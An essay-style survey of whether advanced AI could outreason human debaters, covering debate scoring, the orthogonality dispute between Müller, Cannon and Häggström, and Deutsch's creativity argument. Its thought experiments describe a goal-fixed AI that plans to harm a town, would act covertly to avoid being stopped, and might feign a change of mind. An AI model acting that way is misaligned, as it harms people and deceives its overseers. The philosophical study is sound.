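# Can advanced AI outreason skilled humans in adversarial debate?

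## What counts as outreasoning someone in a debate

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks disagree about whether an advanced AI could outreason a skilled human in adversarial debate, where two sides defend opposing answers to the same question and attack each other's case. Some expect a very capable AI to be intellectually narrow and unable to answer objections, especially objections to its own goals. Others expect it to surpass the best human debaters. If an AI with a harmful goal could not defend that goal against a competent critic, people might be able to expose the fault by arguing with it, or even persuade it to give up the goal. If it could outargue any critic, its success in an argument would be a poor reason to trust it.

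In 2019 an IBM system debated a champion human debater on stage, and in 2026 researchers ran experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. This evidence is hard to interpret because "winning a debate" can mean several things, and a system may achieve one without the others.

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind current chatbots, which developers train on text to predict and produce language. The boldest claims concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has one to test. If an LLM already beats expert debaters at some task, that is fairly good evidence that a superintelligence could too, but an LLM's failure is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system could do.

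### Three set-ups

In a judged debate, two debaters or teams argue before a judge, who decides the debate based on what they say. The judge can be an audience, a trained adjudicator, a paid rater or another AI model. Neither side has to convince the other, and in competitive debating nobody expects them to.

In a persuasion experiment, one party, the persuader, argues for a stance, and researchers measure how much the other, the persuadee, agrees with it. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement, in percentage points, between persuadees and people who had a conversation about something unrelated. The persuadee may push back but is not an opposing debater, and usually has no training in debate, no time to prepare and no case to defend. An AI could therefore have a large persuasive effect and still do badly in a debate against someone who knew the subject.

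Another form is mutual argument, in which two opponents each try to change the other's mind. When two scientists argue about a result, for example, there is no judge or vote, and either, both or neither may change their mind. A human who confronted an AI about its goals would be in a similar position, but mutual argument is much harder to score than judged debates and persuasion experiments.

### Scoring a judged debate

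Public debates often use Oxford-style scoring. *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, from the American debate series Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared US), describes a typical procedure. The audience votes on a motion before anyone speaks. The two sides then give opening remarks, debate each other with a moderator, take audience questions and close with two minutes each. The audience votes again, and the side whose share of the vote has grown more wins.

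In a hypothetical audience of 100 people, 60 support the motion before the debate, 20 oppose it and 20 are undecided. By the end, 4 of the undecided have joined the supporters and 14 have joined the opponents. The opponents win because they gained 14 points to the supporters' 4, even though the motion still leads 64 to 34 and nobody who arrived with an opinion gave it up.

O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, collected the results of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, including one from November 2014 on legalising assisted suicide. Support rose from 63 to 67 percent and opposition from 11 to 22. The opponents won because they gained more, even though they ended with about a third as many votes as the supporters. O'Connell also tried a stricter test, under which a side wins only if it converts both a larger share of the undecided and a larger share of the other side's supporters. The stricter test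 reversed the official result in six of the 88 debates, including the one on assisted suicide.

One problem is that the side that starts behind has more people to win over. Seven of O'Connell's debates began with at least 60 percent of the audience for the motion, and the opponents won six of them, though that is a tiny sample. Most positions started with between 20 and 50 percent of the audience, and O'Connell saw no obvious bias in that range, so the rule may be fair enough in most debates.

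The best-known audience vote on AI risk took place at the Munk Debate of June 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33 percent opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell won because the vote shifted towards them, by 3 percent according to Munk Debates (2023) and 4 percent according to the blog Global Nerdy, though a clear majority still backed the motion. A commenter on the post noted that voting had failed at the end, so attendees had to vote by email, and wondered whether the shift was within the margin of error. The shift was small compared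 with the average gain for a winning side, which Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022) puts at 10.3 percent among voters who had taken a position.

A net shift also hides how many voters switched sides in each direction. O'Connell's voter-by-voter breakdown of a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous shows that support for the motion fell by only one point, even though 26 percent of its original supporters switched to opposing it and 44 percent of its original opponents switched to supporting it.

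The economist Bryan Caplan called Oxford-style voting "deeply flawed" in Econlib (2020), just after winning such a vote himself. He argued that a speaker cannot lose when defending a position that nobody holds at the start. That is slightly too strong, since the speaker's share cannot fall but the other side may still win over more of the undecided. He also suspects that audiences vote for claims they have rarely heard, grasp at once and like the sound of. This complaint seems more damaging, because a debater could be superb at finding such claims without reasoning especially well.

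In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), trained adjudicators decide the result. Four teams of two compete, two on each side of the motion, and each speaker has seven minutes. Teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes beforehand and prepare without coaches or the internet. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth et al., 2025) observes that this discourages statistics and specialist knowledge, so speakers build their cases from principles and plausible scenarios. Opponents may offer short interruptions, and a speaker should accept at least one. The judges then confer and rank the teams from first to fourth, awarding 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and vote if they cannot agree.

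Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows public affairs, has no specialist knowledge and no prior view on the motion, and does not fall for sophistry. They give little credit to bare appeals to emotion or authority. They may not supply rebuttals that the teams did not make, and they credit an argument until an opponent rebuts it, unless it is wildly implausible or contradictory. The text goes back to the 2015 championships. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championships, so the current wording may differ.

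These rules test reasoning more closely than an audience vote does, but they cover only what the debaters said. A false premise that sounds plausible still helps the team that relied on it if no one challenges it. Making more arguments earns nothing in itself, but a team can still gain by making more than its opponents have time to answer.

Trained judges also disagree, both with each other and with lay judges. Monash Debaters' *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* reports on an elite 2014 tournament where researchers added panels of people with no debating experience alongside the expert panels in 20 preliminary debates. In 44 percent of cases, the lay and expert rankings were identical or differed only in the order of two neighbouring teams, and they were never close to opposite. Still, the lay panels would have sent two different teams to the four-team final. No expert panel started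 out in complete agreement, and first impressions differed widely in about 30 percent of the debates. One panel's verdict is therefore weak evidence about who argued better, and a long run of verdicts is much stronger evidence.

### Four achievements

Winning over the judge, answering every objection, being right, and changing one's mind when shown to be wrong are separate achievements. Suppose an engineer and a contractor's spokesman argue before a town council about whether an old bridge can carry lorries, and the spokesman insists that it can. He might win the vote with a confident speech without answering the engineer's question about a corroded bearing. He might answer every question well and still be wrong, because the bridge has a fatal crack where neither of them has looked. He might be right by luck. And he might or might not drop his case if he saw the crack. The three set-ups differ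 in which of these achievements they can detect.

Judged debates measure winning the judge directly. The nearest thing to it in a persuasion experiment is the persuasive effect.

Whether a debater has answered every objection is harder to observe. An Oxford-style vote does not record it. British Parliamentary judges track whether important arguments received an adequate reply, but a seven-minute speech is too short for a long exchange, and speakers choose which interruptions to accept. A persuasion experiment tests it only to the extent that the persuadee raises objections. The best test would probably be an untimed argument in which the debater and an expert opponent challenge each other, followed by a point-by-point check of the transcript, though even this would cover only the objections someone thought to raise.

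None of the set-ups can measure whether a debater is right unless someone independently knows the answer, and for most policy motions nobody does. Researchers can avoid this problem in a judged debate by giving the debaters a question with a known answer, hiding the answer from the judge, and counting how often the judge reaches it.

Competitive debating cannot measure whether debaters change their minds, and it discourages them from doing so. Debaters do not choose their side, and WUDC's rules require them to stay consistent with their partner and with the other team on their side. Debaters call breaking this rule "knifing". A speaker can concede a point but not the motion. Persuasion experiments measure the persuadee's opinion, so they don't penalize a persuader who never changes position. In mutual argument either party can give way, but an observer then has to know whether the objection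 was good, because a system that yielded to every confident challenger would change its mind often and reason badly.

The sense of "outreasoning" that matters most here is answering objections and conceding the sound ones. People who expect a narrow AI and people who expect an unbeatable debater disagree mainly about whether AI could do the first and would do the second. Winning over the judge is evidence of outreasoning, but how strong that evidence is depends on the judge.

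### Credences and Bayes' rule

A vote for or against a motion measures opinion less finely than a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 attendees before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Attendees gave their probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Such a survey would detect a person's move from 20 to 40 percent, but a vote might not.

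Whether people should argue about AI risk in credences at all is a dispute of its own. Those who favour the practice usually appeal to Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that they take as the standard for revising beliefs. To find the new credence in a hypothesis, multiply the old credence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

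P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose that 2 percent of a factory's light bulbs are faulty, and that a testing device buzzes for 90 percent of faulty bulbs and 5 percent of sound ones. Someone tests a bulb picked at random, and the device buzzes. Out of 1,000 bulbs, the device would buzz for 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. So 18 of the 67 bulbs that set it off are faulty, and the credence that this bulb is faulty should rise from 2 percent to about 27 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result: 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27.

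The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who thought half of the factory's bulbs were faulty would hear the same buzz and arrive at about 95 percent. Both people would have applied the rule correctly, and they would still disagree. With light bulbs, they could settle the starting figure by checking a few hundred more.

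## Arguments that a capable AI would be narrow and unable to answer objections

People who expect a very capable AI to be bad at defending its own goals usually give one of two arguments. Some say that an AI with a fixed goal cannot question it, which would make its intelligence narrower than a human's. Others, who follow the physicist David Deutsch, say that a machine would need creativity to be more than a tool, and that creativity would make it a person, as open to criticism as anyone else. Both arguments imply that an AI is unlikely to defend an absurd goal brilliantly and never give it up.

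### The argument from fixed goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon based their argument on fixed goals in a 2021 paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They criticised a standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they reduced to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

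The premise about goals is a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom makes the slightly weaker claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it were clever enough, it might turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

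Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, meaning abilities at or above the human level in every relevant field.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and about whether one's goals are worth having.
3. An AI that thought about its goals in this way would not keep just any goal.
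4. An AI that could not do so would have only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to a given end, and would be too limited to escape control.
5. So an AI that could escape human control could not have just any goal.

A chess program is a simple example of instrumental intelligence because it searches for winning moves but cannot consider whether the game is worth winning. Müller and Cannon's example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. Writers who worry about AI readily suppose that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they never suppose it would conclude that killing all humans is bad or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its insight arbitrary.

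They conclude only that this argument for the danger fails, not that AI is safe, and they allow that they may have missed a better one. If they are right, then in a debate an AI with an absurd goal would be either too limited to answer a critic who questioned the goal, or reflective enough for the critic to win it over.

### Why an AI might keep an absurd goal

The mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He considers it an open question whether the AI would do so often. He disagrees with Müller and Cannon mainly about what would happen next.

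An agent needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another. Suppose someone asks the paperclip AI whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it can only judge the alternative by how many paperclips would result. A version of itself that cared about ecosystems would make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal even though it fully understands the alternative.

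Häggström also thinks that "accessible" is ambiguous in the complaint about the Go player. It can mean that an AI can consider whether a thought is true, or that the AI can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any thought that humans can, but greater intelligence makes false beliefs harder to reach. A very intelligent system could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not end up believing it.

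Häggström then suggests that, for an AI that values only wins at Go, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", so "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is false. An AI that understood English would know that people do not use the word that way, but his argument doesn't depend on this definition. If the critic defines "bad" as "causing more suffering than pleasure", he imagines the AI reacting with "Yes, but so what". It can agree that killing everyone is bad in that sense and carry on.

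Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to imply that an AI could not even consider certain ethical claims. When they discussed their paper online, several critics objected on similar grounds. One replied that agents can consider any claim without being moved by it. Another, who believed in objective moral truths, granted that the AI would discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how this knowledge would change its behaviour. The thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and leaves open which ethical beliefs it can hold.

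Another objection was that people are poor evidence for Müller and Cannon's third premise. Someone raised by their parents to make paperclips might stop after leaving home, but perhaps they only made paperclips to please their parents. In that case they have dropped an instrumental goal and kept the final one. Müller and Cannon replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that perhaps an agent does have to keep some goals fixed to judge anything at all. This concedes a lot, because Häggström's mechanism needs a standard that stays fixed while the agent judges its goals.

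The authors had a better answer to a critic who offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent that pursues a fixed goal with enormous skill but needs far more computing power than any real computer has. They replied that it cannot reason about its goals at all, so it does not show that a reflective agent would keep its goals. That seems right, but the example still casts doubt on the premise that an unreflective AI would be too limited to escape control. An AI might only need to be better than people at engineering and planning, and neither obviously requires it to ask what its goal is for.

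### A conversation about buttons

Suppose an AI has one trivial final goal, to make as many shirt buttons as possible blue. It runs a dye works and plans to divert the town's water supply to the vats. A philosopher tries to talk it out of the plan.

She begins by pointing out that the dye the AI has chosen will wash out within a month. The AI checks, finds that she is right, and changes the dye because the original plan would have produced fewer blue buttons.

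Next she says that people in the town will go thirsty. The AI agrees, and gives a better estimate than hers of how many will fall ill. When she calls this cruel, the AI agrees that it is, in the ordinary sense of the word, and can explain why it is wrong by the standards of Kant, Mill and her own last book. It does not change the plan, because nothing she has said bears on the number of blue buttons.

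She asks why anybody should care about blue buttons. The AI replies that nobody else has to, and asks why she cares about thirst. She says she cares because it hurts. The AI asks why that matters, and after a few more rounds she says it just does. The AI says it is in the same position with buttons.

She then tells it that the townspeople will burn down the dye works if they lose their water. This time it drops the plan, but its goal is the same, and it would go ahead if it found a way to take the water without anyone noticing.

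On her way out, she asks whether a half-blue button counts, and the AI has no ready answer. If nothing in its goal settles the question, the AI will have to settle it some other way, and an argument might then influence the goal itself. Real systems may well have goals with many such gaps. A goal like "as many blue buttons as possible" is much tidier than any goal a person seems to have, and perhaps much tidier than any that training would produce in a machine.

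The AI has answered nearly all of its opponent's objections and conceded every factual one. If cruelty gives every agent a reason to stop, whatever that agent's goals, then the AI has refused a sound objection and she has found a blind spot. Otherwise, she has no further mistake to point out. An observer who expected the AI to run out of answers would be wrong in either case.

Häggström does describe a case where reasoning would change an AI's final goal. A still more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip AI and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip AI refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip AI rewrites its goal. Even here, it changes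 its goal because of a threat and a bribe, not because of the merits of ecosystems.

The philosopher could win on the merits only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make such an agent act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Philosophers dispute each of its three parts.

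The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that an AI that abandoned paperclips for this reason never had them as its final goal. Its goal was something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like paperclips, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

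One possibility between total rigidity and moral convergence, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong, is that reflection leads AIs with many different starting goals towards a handful of stable ones. A critic could then persuade an AI to abandon its original goal but not to adopt hers. Even full convergence might not help people much. If morality truly required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

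The argument from fixed goals therefore gives no reason to expect an AI that cannot answer objections. Even so, some AIs might change their goals after thinking about them, particularly if those goals were vague or conflicting to begin with.

### Deutsch's argument from creativity

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, starts from a theory of how knowledge grows. He has developed critical rationalism, the view of the philosopher Karl Popper that people gain knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. (Critical rationalists also object to putting probabilities on theories, which is a separate dispute.) From this he and his followers draw an argument about AI:

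1. New explanations require creativity, meaning the ability to come up with new ideas and criticise them.
2. A program that only pursues a fixed objective has no creativity, however well it performs.
3. Creativity is all or nothing, so a system that can create any new knowledge can create every kind that humans can.
4. A creative machine would treat its goals as ideas, which it could criticise and change. It would be a person.
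5. Humans could, in principle, think anything that such a machine could think.

If these arguments are right, an AI that cannot question its goal would be a narrow tool, and an AI with the full range of human thought would be someone a critic could persuade. In either case, people could eventually understand the AI's ideas.

Deutsch (2019) argues for the first two premises in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, using chess as his main example. A chess game has far too many possible continuations to search them all. Deutsch says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines that are likely to win. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with human-like creativity, could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose to lose, play for the most interesting position or invent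 a different game. A chess program plays well because its designers have excluded such ideas.

He concludes that improving ordinary AI does not bring developers closer to AGI. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, reports that he called AI, considered as a computer program, "the opposite of AGI". In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that the attempt to build AGI had made no progress in six decades, although the laws of physics imply that AGI must be possible.

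*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case for the third premise. It draws an analogy with computers. Washing machines often contain general-purpose chips, because a chip that can run any program is cheaper to make than one that can only run a washing machine. Similarly, the post argues, a mind that could guess and criticise in only some fields would be harder to build than one that could do so in all of them. It concludes that human intelligence must have arrived in a single jump, and that AI will too. On this account, dogs have no creativity. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has none either, because the creativity came from its programmers.

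The fifth premise rests on a result in the theory of computation, that any universal computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory. The human brain is a universal computer, so Deutsch infers that AGIs could have advantages over humans only in speed and memory, and that humans could use the same technology to catch up. He therefore rejects the fear that people would be to AGIs as insects are to people.

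### Whether creativity comes in degrees

The washing-machine analogy is weaker than it looks. The LessWrong post itself describes dogs' brains as universal computers that cannot create knowledge, so a universal computer need not be a universal thinker. A general-purpose chip can run any program, but somebody has to write it, and there is no obvious reason a program for guessing and criticising could not be good at some subjects and hopeless at others.

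In the 2022 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel pressed Deutsch on this point with the example of a cat. The cat, which has never seen another cat open a door, climbs onto a counter, jumps at the handle and opens it. This looks like a guess followed by a test, and so like a limited form of creativity.

Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings. He compared the cat to a wolf running through a forest, which has never met that exact pattern of trees either. He said this involves no creativity, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. That cannot be the right test, because Deutsch accepts in his 2019 essay that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and such a program also does the same thing whenever the circumstances are exactly the same. He would have to show that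 the cat's solution was already in its genes, which is much harder than observing that the cat is predictable.

Patel also cited a survey that placed 21 to 24 percent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where they could not reliably add up a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, he asked, could these adults have invented quantum computing? Deutsch said that in principle they could, unless they had brain damage. He attributed the difference to what they have learned and what they want to learn, and compared them to an English speaker who might like to know Mandarin but never wants it enough to do the work.

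Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies of identical twins raised in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about what one would expect if the same person took the test twice. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share and researchers have not identified. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

This dispute may not matter for a debate, because a person who could have understood an argument after ten years of different schooling still cannot answer it during the debate. The same applies to the claim that humans could match an AGI's speed and memory by using its technology. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an online reply to critical rationalists by an author who signs as Eli, accepts that humans can in principle represent any idea that a computer can. But it points out that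 a person needs vastly more computation than a simple program does to multiply two numbers. A human debater who would need a week to work through a reply loses the round, even if humans can understand every idea in it.

Other critics have looked for machines that are partly creative. One, commenting on the LessWrong post, cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from little more than their rules. The post's defenders replied that the programmers had picked a kind of problem that suited their method, and asked to see the same program do chemistry, poetry or knitting. One commenter argued that anything able to generate ideas and test them by experiment could also, in theory, scuba-dive and run a nail salon. A critic responded with the example of Adam and Eve, two robot scientists that formed hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments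 that could refute as many of them as possible, and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. According to the critic, the robots rediscovered known facts about cells, and later versions made new discoveries about genes.

The robots are a better example than AlphaZero because they generated and tested ideas, and Popper's method consists of guessing and then trying to refute the guess. As the critic acknowledged, they did not play chess or the piano. They seem to have done a little of what scientists do, in one small field, so the simplest description is that they had a little of the ability.

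A commenter on *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong page about another of Deutsch's essays, went further, arguing that all creativity is a form of search, which gets more efficient with experience. Deutsch partly agrees. He describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas, but one in which people invent and revise their objectives as they go. Both accept that machines can search, but Deutsch denies that a search can produce new explanations when someone else has fixed its objective.

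### People who resist good arguments

Even if Deutsch is right about creativity and a creative machine would be a person, his conclusion that critics could argue with it needs more support, because people are often hard to persuade.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory makes the difficulty worse. He believes that early humans were already capable of creative thought, and that their cultures suppressed it so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, most creative minds that have ever existed shielded their central ideas from criticism all their lives.

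He would answer that their obsession made them less capable. He writes that the more a person's creativity is forced into a single obsessive channel, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. On this view, an AGI obsessed with paperclips would be a poor strategist and probably a poor debater. This may be true of someone who cannot question anything, but it is much less plausible for someone who questions everything except one aim. The mathematician Andrew Wiles devoted years to trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and was still inventive about how to do it.

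*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* agrees with Deutsch's followers that an AGI's goals would be ideas, that the AGI would criticise them and that they would probably change. Its more general reply is that people always criticise a goal by the standard of some other goal. A student deciding whether to become a doctor may ask whether it would make him happy, earn him money or save lives. If a stranger tells him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because there would then be more orange things in the world, he will see that the conclusion follows but ignore it because he doesn't care how much of the world is orange.

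The student can then question the goals he used as standards, and the goals behind those. Eventually he reaches goals he holds for no further reason, or a circle of goals that support each other. According to the reply, human goals rest on inherited reactions such as empathy, loneliness, curiosity and a sense of fairness. Two people who argue about ethics can usually appeal to some of these. A machine might share hardly any of them, so its critic would have little to appeal to.

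The reply uses sexuality as evidence that goals can survive free criticism. Its author has often handed out worksheets asking for people's intuitions about it, and he reports that asexual people generally would not want a pill that gave them a sex drive, while people with a strong sex drive would hate to lose theirs. Both groups can examine their preference as much as they like, and both endorse what they already have. The evidence is informal, but the pattern is believable, and nobody would say that either group was failing to understand the other's arguments.

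Some of Deutsch's followers add that moral knowledge grows along with other knowledge, so a mind able to master physics would also see why murder is wrong. In the conversation about buttons, the AI saw why people call cruelty wrong and could explain it better than its visitor could.

Critical rationalists do not claim that every AGI would be good. Deutsch expects that some would be criminals, and *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that they would be no more of a threat than evil humans are. The reply to critical rationalists reports that they also accepted its summary of their position, which included the admission that an AGI might get stuck on a bad set of ideas for a while, as people do, and that a very powerful one could do a great deal of damage before it got unstuck. This admission leaves considerable room for the opponent that their argument was supposed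 to rule out.

### What each argument predicts

If Müller and Cannon are right, developers should find it harder to hold more general AI systems to an arbitrary goal, because those systems would see what was wrong with it. On Häggström's view, a system might explain an ethical objection as well as any philosopher without changing its behavior, unless the objection showed that its plan would fail by the system's own standard.

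An experimenter could train a system to pursue a trivial goal, confirm that it can state the main objections to that goal, and see whether its behaviour changes after someone raises them. The system's behaviour is better evidence than what it says, because a system with a hidden goal might have strong reasons to claim that it had changed its mind.

Today's LLMs would be awkward subjects for this experiment because they learn from human writing and developers often train them to accept correction. If one gave up its trivial goal, it might only be imitating a reasonable person or going along with the user. It would be more impressive if it accepted good arguments and rejected bad ones presented just as confidently. Müller and Cannon's view also requires different systems to change in similar directions. In the online discussion, they said they assumed the results of reflection would not be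 random. A critic replied that the results could be far from random and still terrible, for instance if AIs converged on the belief that humans were evil beings who had enslaved them.

By contrast, if Deutsch is right, no system with a fixed objective should produce a new explanation, however large it is. AI should not progress gradually to solving the full range of problems that humans can solve. Any system that did become creative should show other signs of being a person, such as dropping its assigned task for one it found more interesting.

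One test that his followers proposed now looks doubtful. The LessWrong post said that AlphaGo could not learn to ride a bicycle or post to LessWrong, and that a system able to do such things would already be fully universal. LLMs can write a forum post on almost any subject, so either they are universal knowledge creators or writing forum posts was a poor test. Critical rationalists would presumably say the test was poor, on the grounds that an LLM only recombines what people have written. But then they need a test that distinguishes recombining old ideas from having new ones, and they need to choose it before seeing what the next system does.

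In the interview with Patel, Deutsch accepted that a program might find winning moves in chess or make money by spotting unusual trades, but he credited the person who thought of looking for them. He said the idea that people would want a smartphone was different, and that an AGI could have had it, "but no AI could".

### Mathematics as a test of creativity

Deutsch has since endorsed a more demanding test, which came up in a public conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including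 why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

Asking for a story makes sense on his view that general intelligence consists mainly in choosing one's own motivations. But the story is the easiest part of the test to fake, because an LLM can write a plausible account of why it chose a problem that a person chose for it. A complete record of what the system did, including what people asked it to do and which approaches it abandoned, would be better evidence.

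A mathematical proof can be checked sooner than a theory of quantum gravity, which might take decades to confirm, because checking a proof doesn't require an experiment. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, anyone can use a program called a proof checker to verify every step, without having to trust the AI or the company behind it. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, specialists have to read it, and they can miss a serious error for some time.

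A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a small slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Specialists also have to search for earlier proofs. Nobody can tell from the finished proof whether the main idea came from the AI, its training data or a mathematician who suggested a promising approach. A developer's announcement that its model has solved an open problem does not independently establish any of this.

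Suppose a result passes all these checks: it is correct and new, and the record shows that the AI found the key idea without help. Critical rationalists could still say that the programmers supplied the creativity, as they said about AlphaGo, but that would be hard to believe if the programmers could not follow the proof. They could also say that finding a proof is a search with a fixed objective and does not explain anything. This reply is more serious, since some proofs are long calculations that don't show mathematicians why the theorem is true. It is much less convincing when the proof introduces a new concept that mathematicians go on to use for other problems.

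Or they could accept that the AI was creative. By their own premises, it would then be a person, able to create any knowledge humans can and to criticise its own goals. But if it kept working on whatever problems people gave it and showed no sign of wanting to do anything else, it would be a counterexample to the argument, because it would have created new knowledge without the independence that is supposed to come with it.

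An AI that proves a famous conjecture on request has shown that it can find a proof, but not that it can choose a question worth asking, because people had already chosen this one. Deutsch's test would require it to pick a question that nobody had given it, preferably one that mathematicians had overlooked, and to give reasons for the choice that hold up under their scrutiny. An AI could fail that part of the test and still be very good at answering objections, because in a debate the opponent supplies the questions.

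## Arguments that AI would surpass expert debaters

Debating takes several skills, and there are better reasons to expect AI to surpass people at some than at others. An AI that was far ahead in two or three might win most of its debates even if it were no better than people at the rest.

### The skills a debater needs

LLMs should have an advantage over human debaters in recalling evidence, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In a debate over whether a city should make its buses free, for example, it helps to know which cities have tried it and what happened. But LLMs also sometimes invent a source or get a figure wrong, which can badly hurt their case if an opponent notices. The advantage would be smaller in British Parliamentary debating, where specialist knowledge counts for less.

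A fact helps a debater only if they can recall it at the right moment. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) criticized Bostrom in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, arguing that a large memory with reliable indexing and retrieval matters more than raw speed. He thought people had overrated Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In his view, it won largely because it could press the buzzer faster than a human hand can.

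AI systems already write much faster than people. In the written conversations arranged for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems answered with 294 words in under a second. The ability to produce more text would matter much less in a seven-minute speech, since both sides can fit in roughly the same number of words. But the AI would still have more time to think about which words to use.

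An AI could spend some of that time anticipating replies. For example, it could write a case for free buses, write the ten best attacks on it, and repair the case after each one. The weakness of this method is that the same system writes the case and the attacks, so if it overlooks the bus drivers' union in the case, it may well do so in the attacks too.

AI seems well suited to detecting inconsistencies in an opponent's case. If an opponent makes 100 separate claims, there are 4,950 pairs that might contradict each other, and no human can check them all while listening to a speech. However, few real inconsistencies are plain contradictions. For example, a debater might say that free buses would cut traffic and, ten minutes later, that most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked. Both claims could be true, but the second removes much of the reason to believe the first, and an AI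 would need some understanding of how people travel to notice this. It would also have to decide which inconsistencies to mention, because a judge would soon tire of hearing all of them.

A debater also needs to understand what the judge already believes, cares about and will find hard to follow. A human expert may have argued in front of a few hundred judges, while an AI could learn from the reactions of many thousands. So far, though, LLMs have gained little from knowing about the person they are talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) gave some LLMs information about the people they were trying to persuade, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and none of the personalization methods tested added more than one point. Perhaps a few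 facts about a person do little to help predict what would change their mind, or perhaps these LLMs used them badly.

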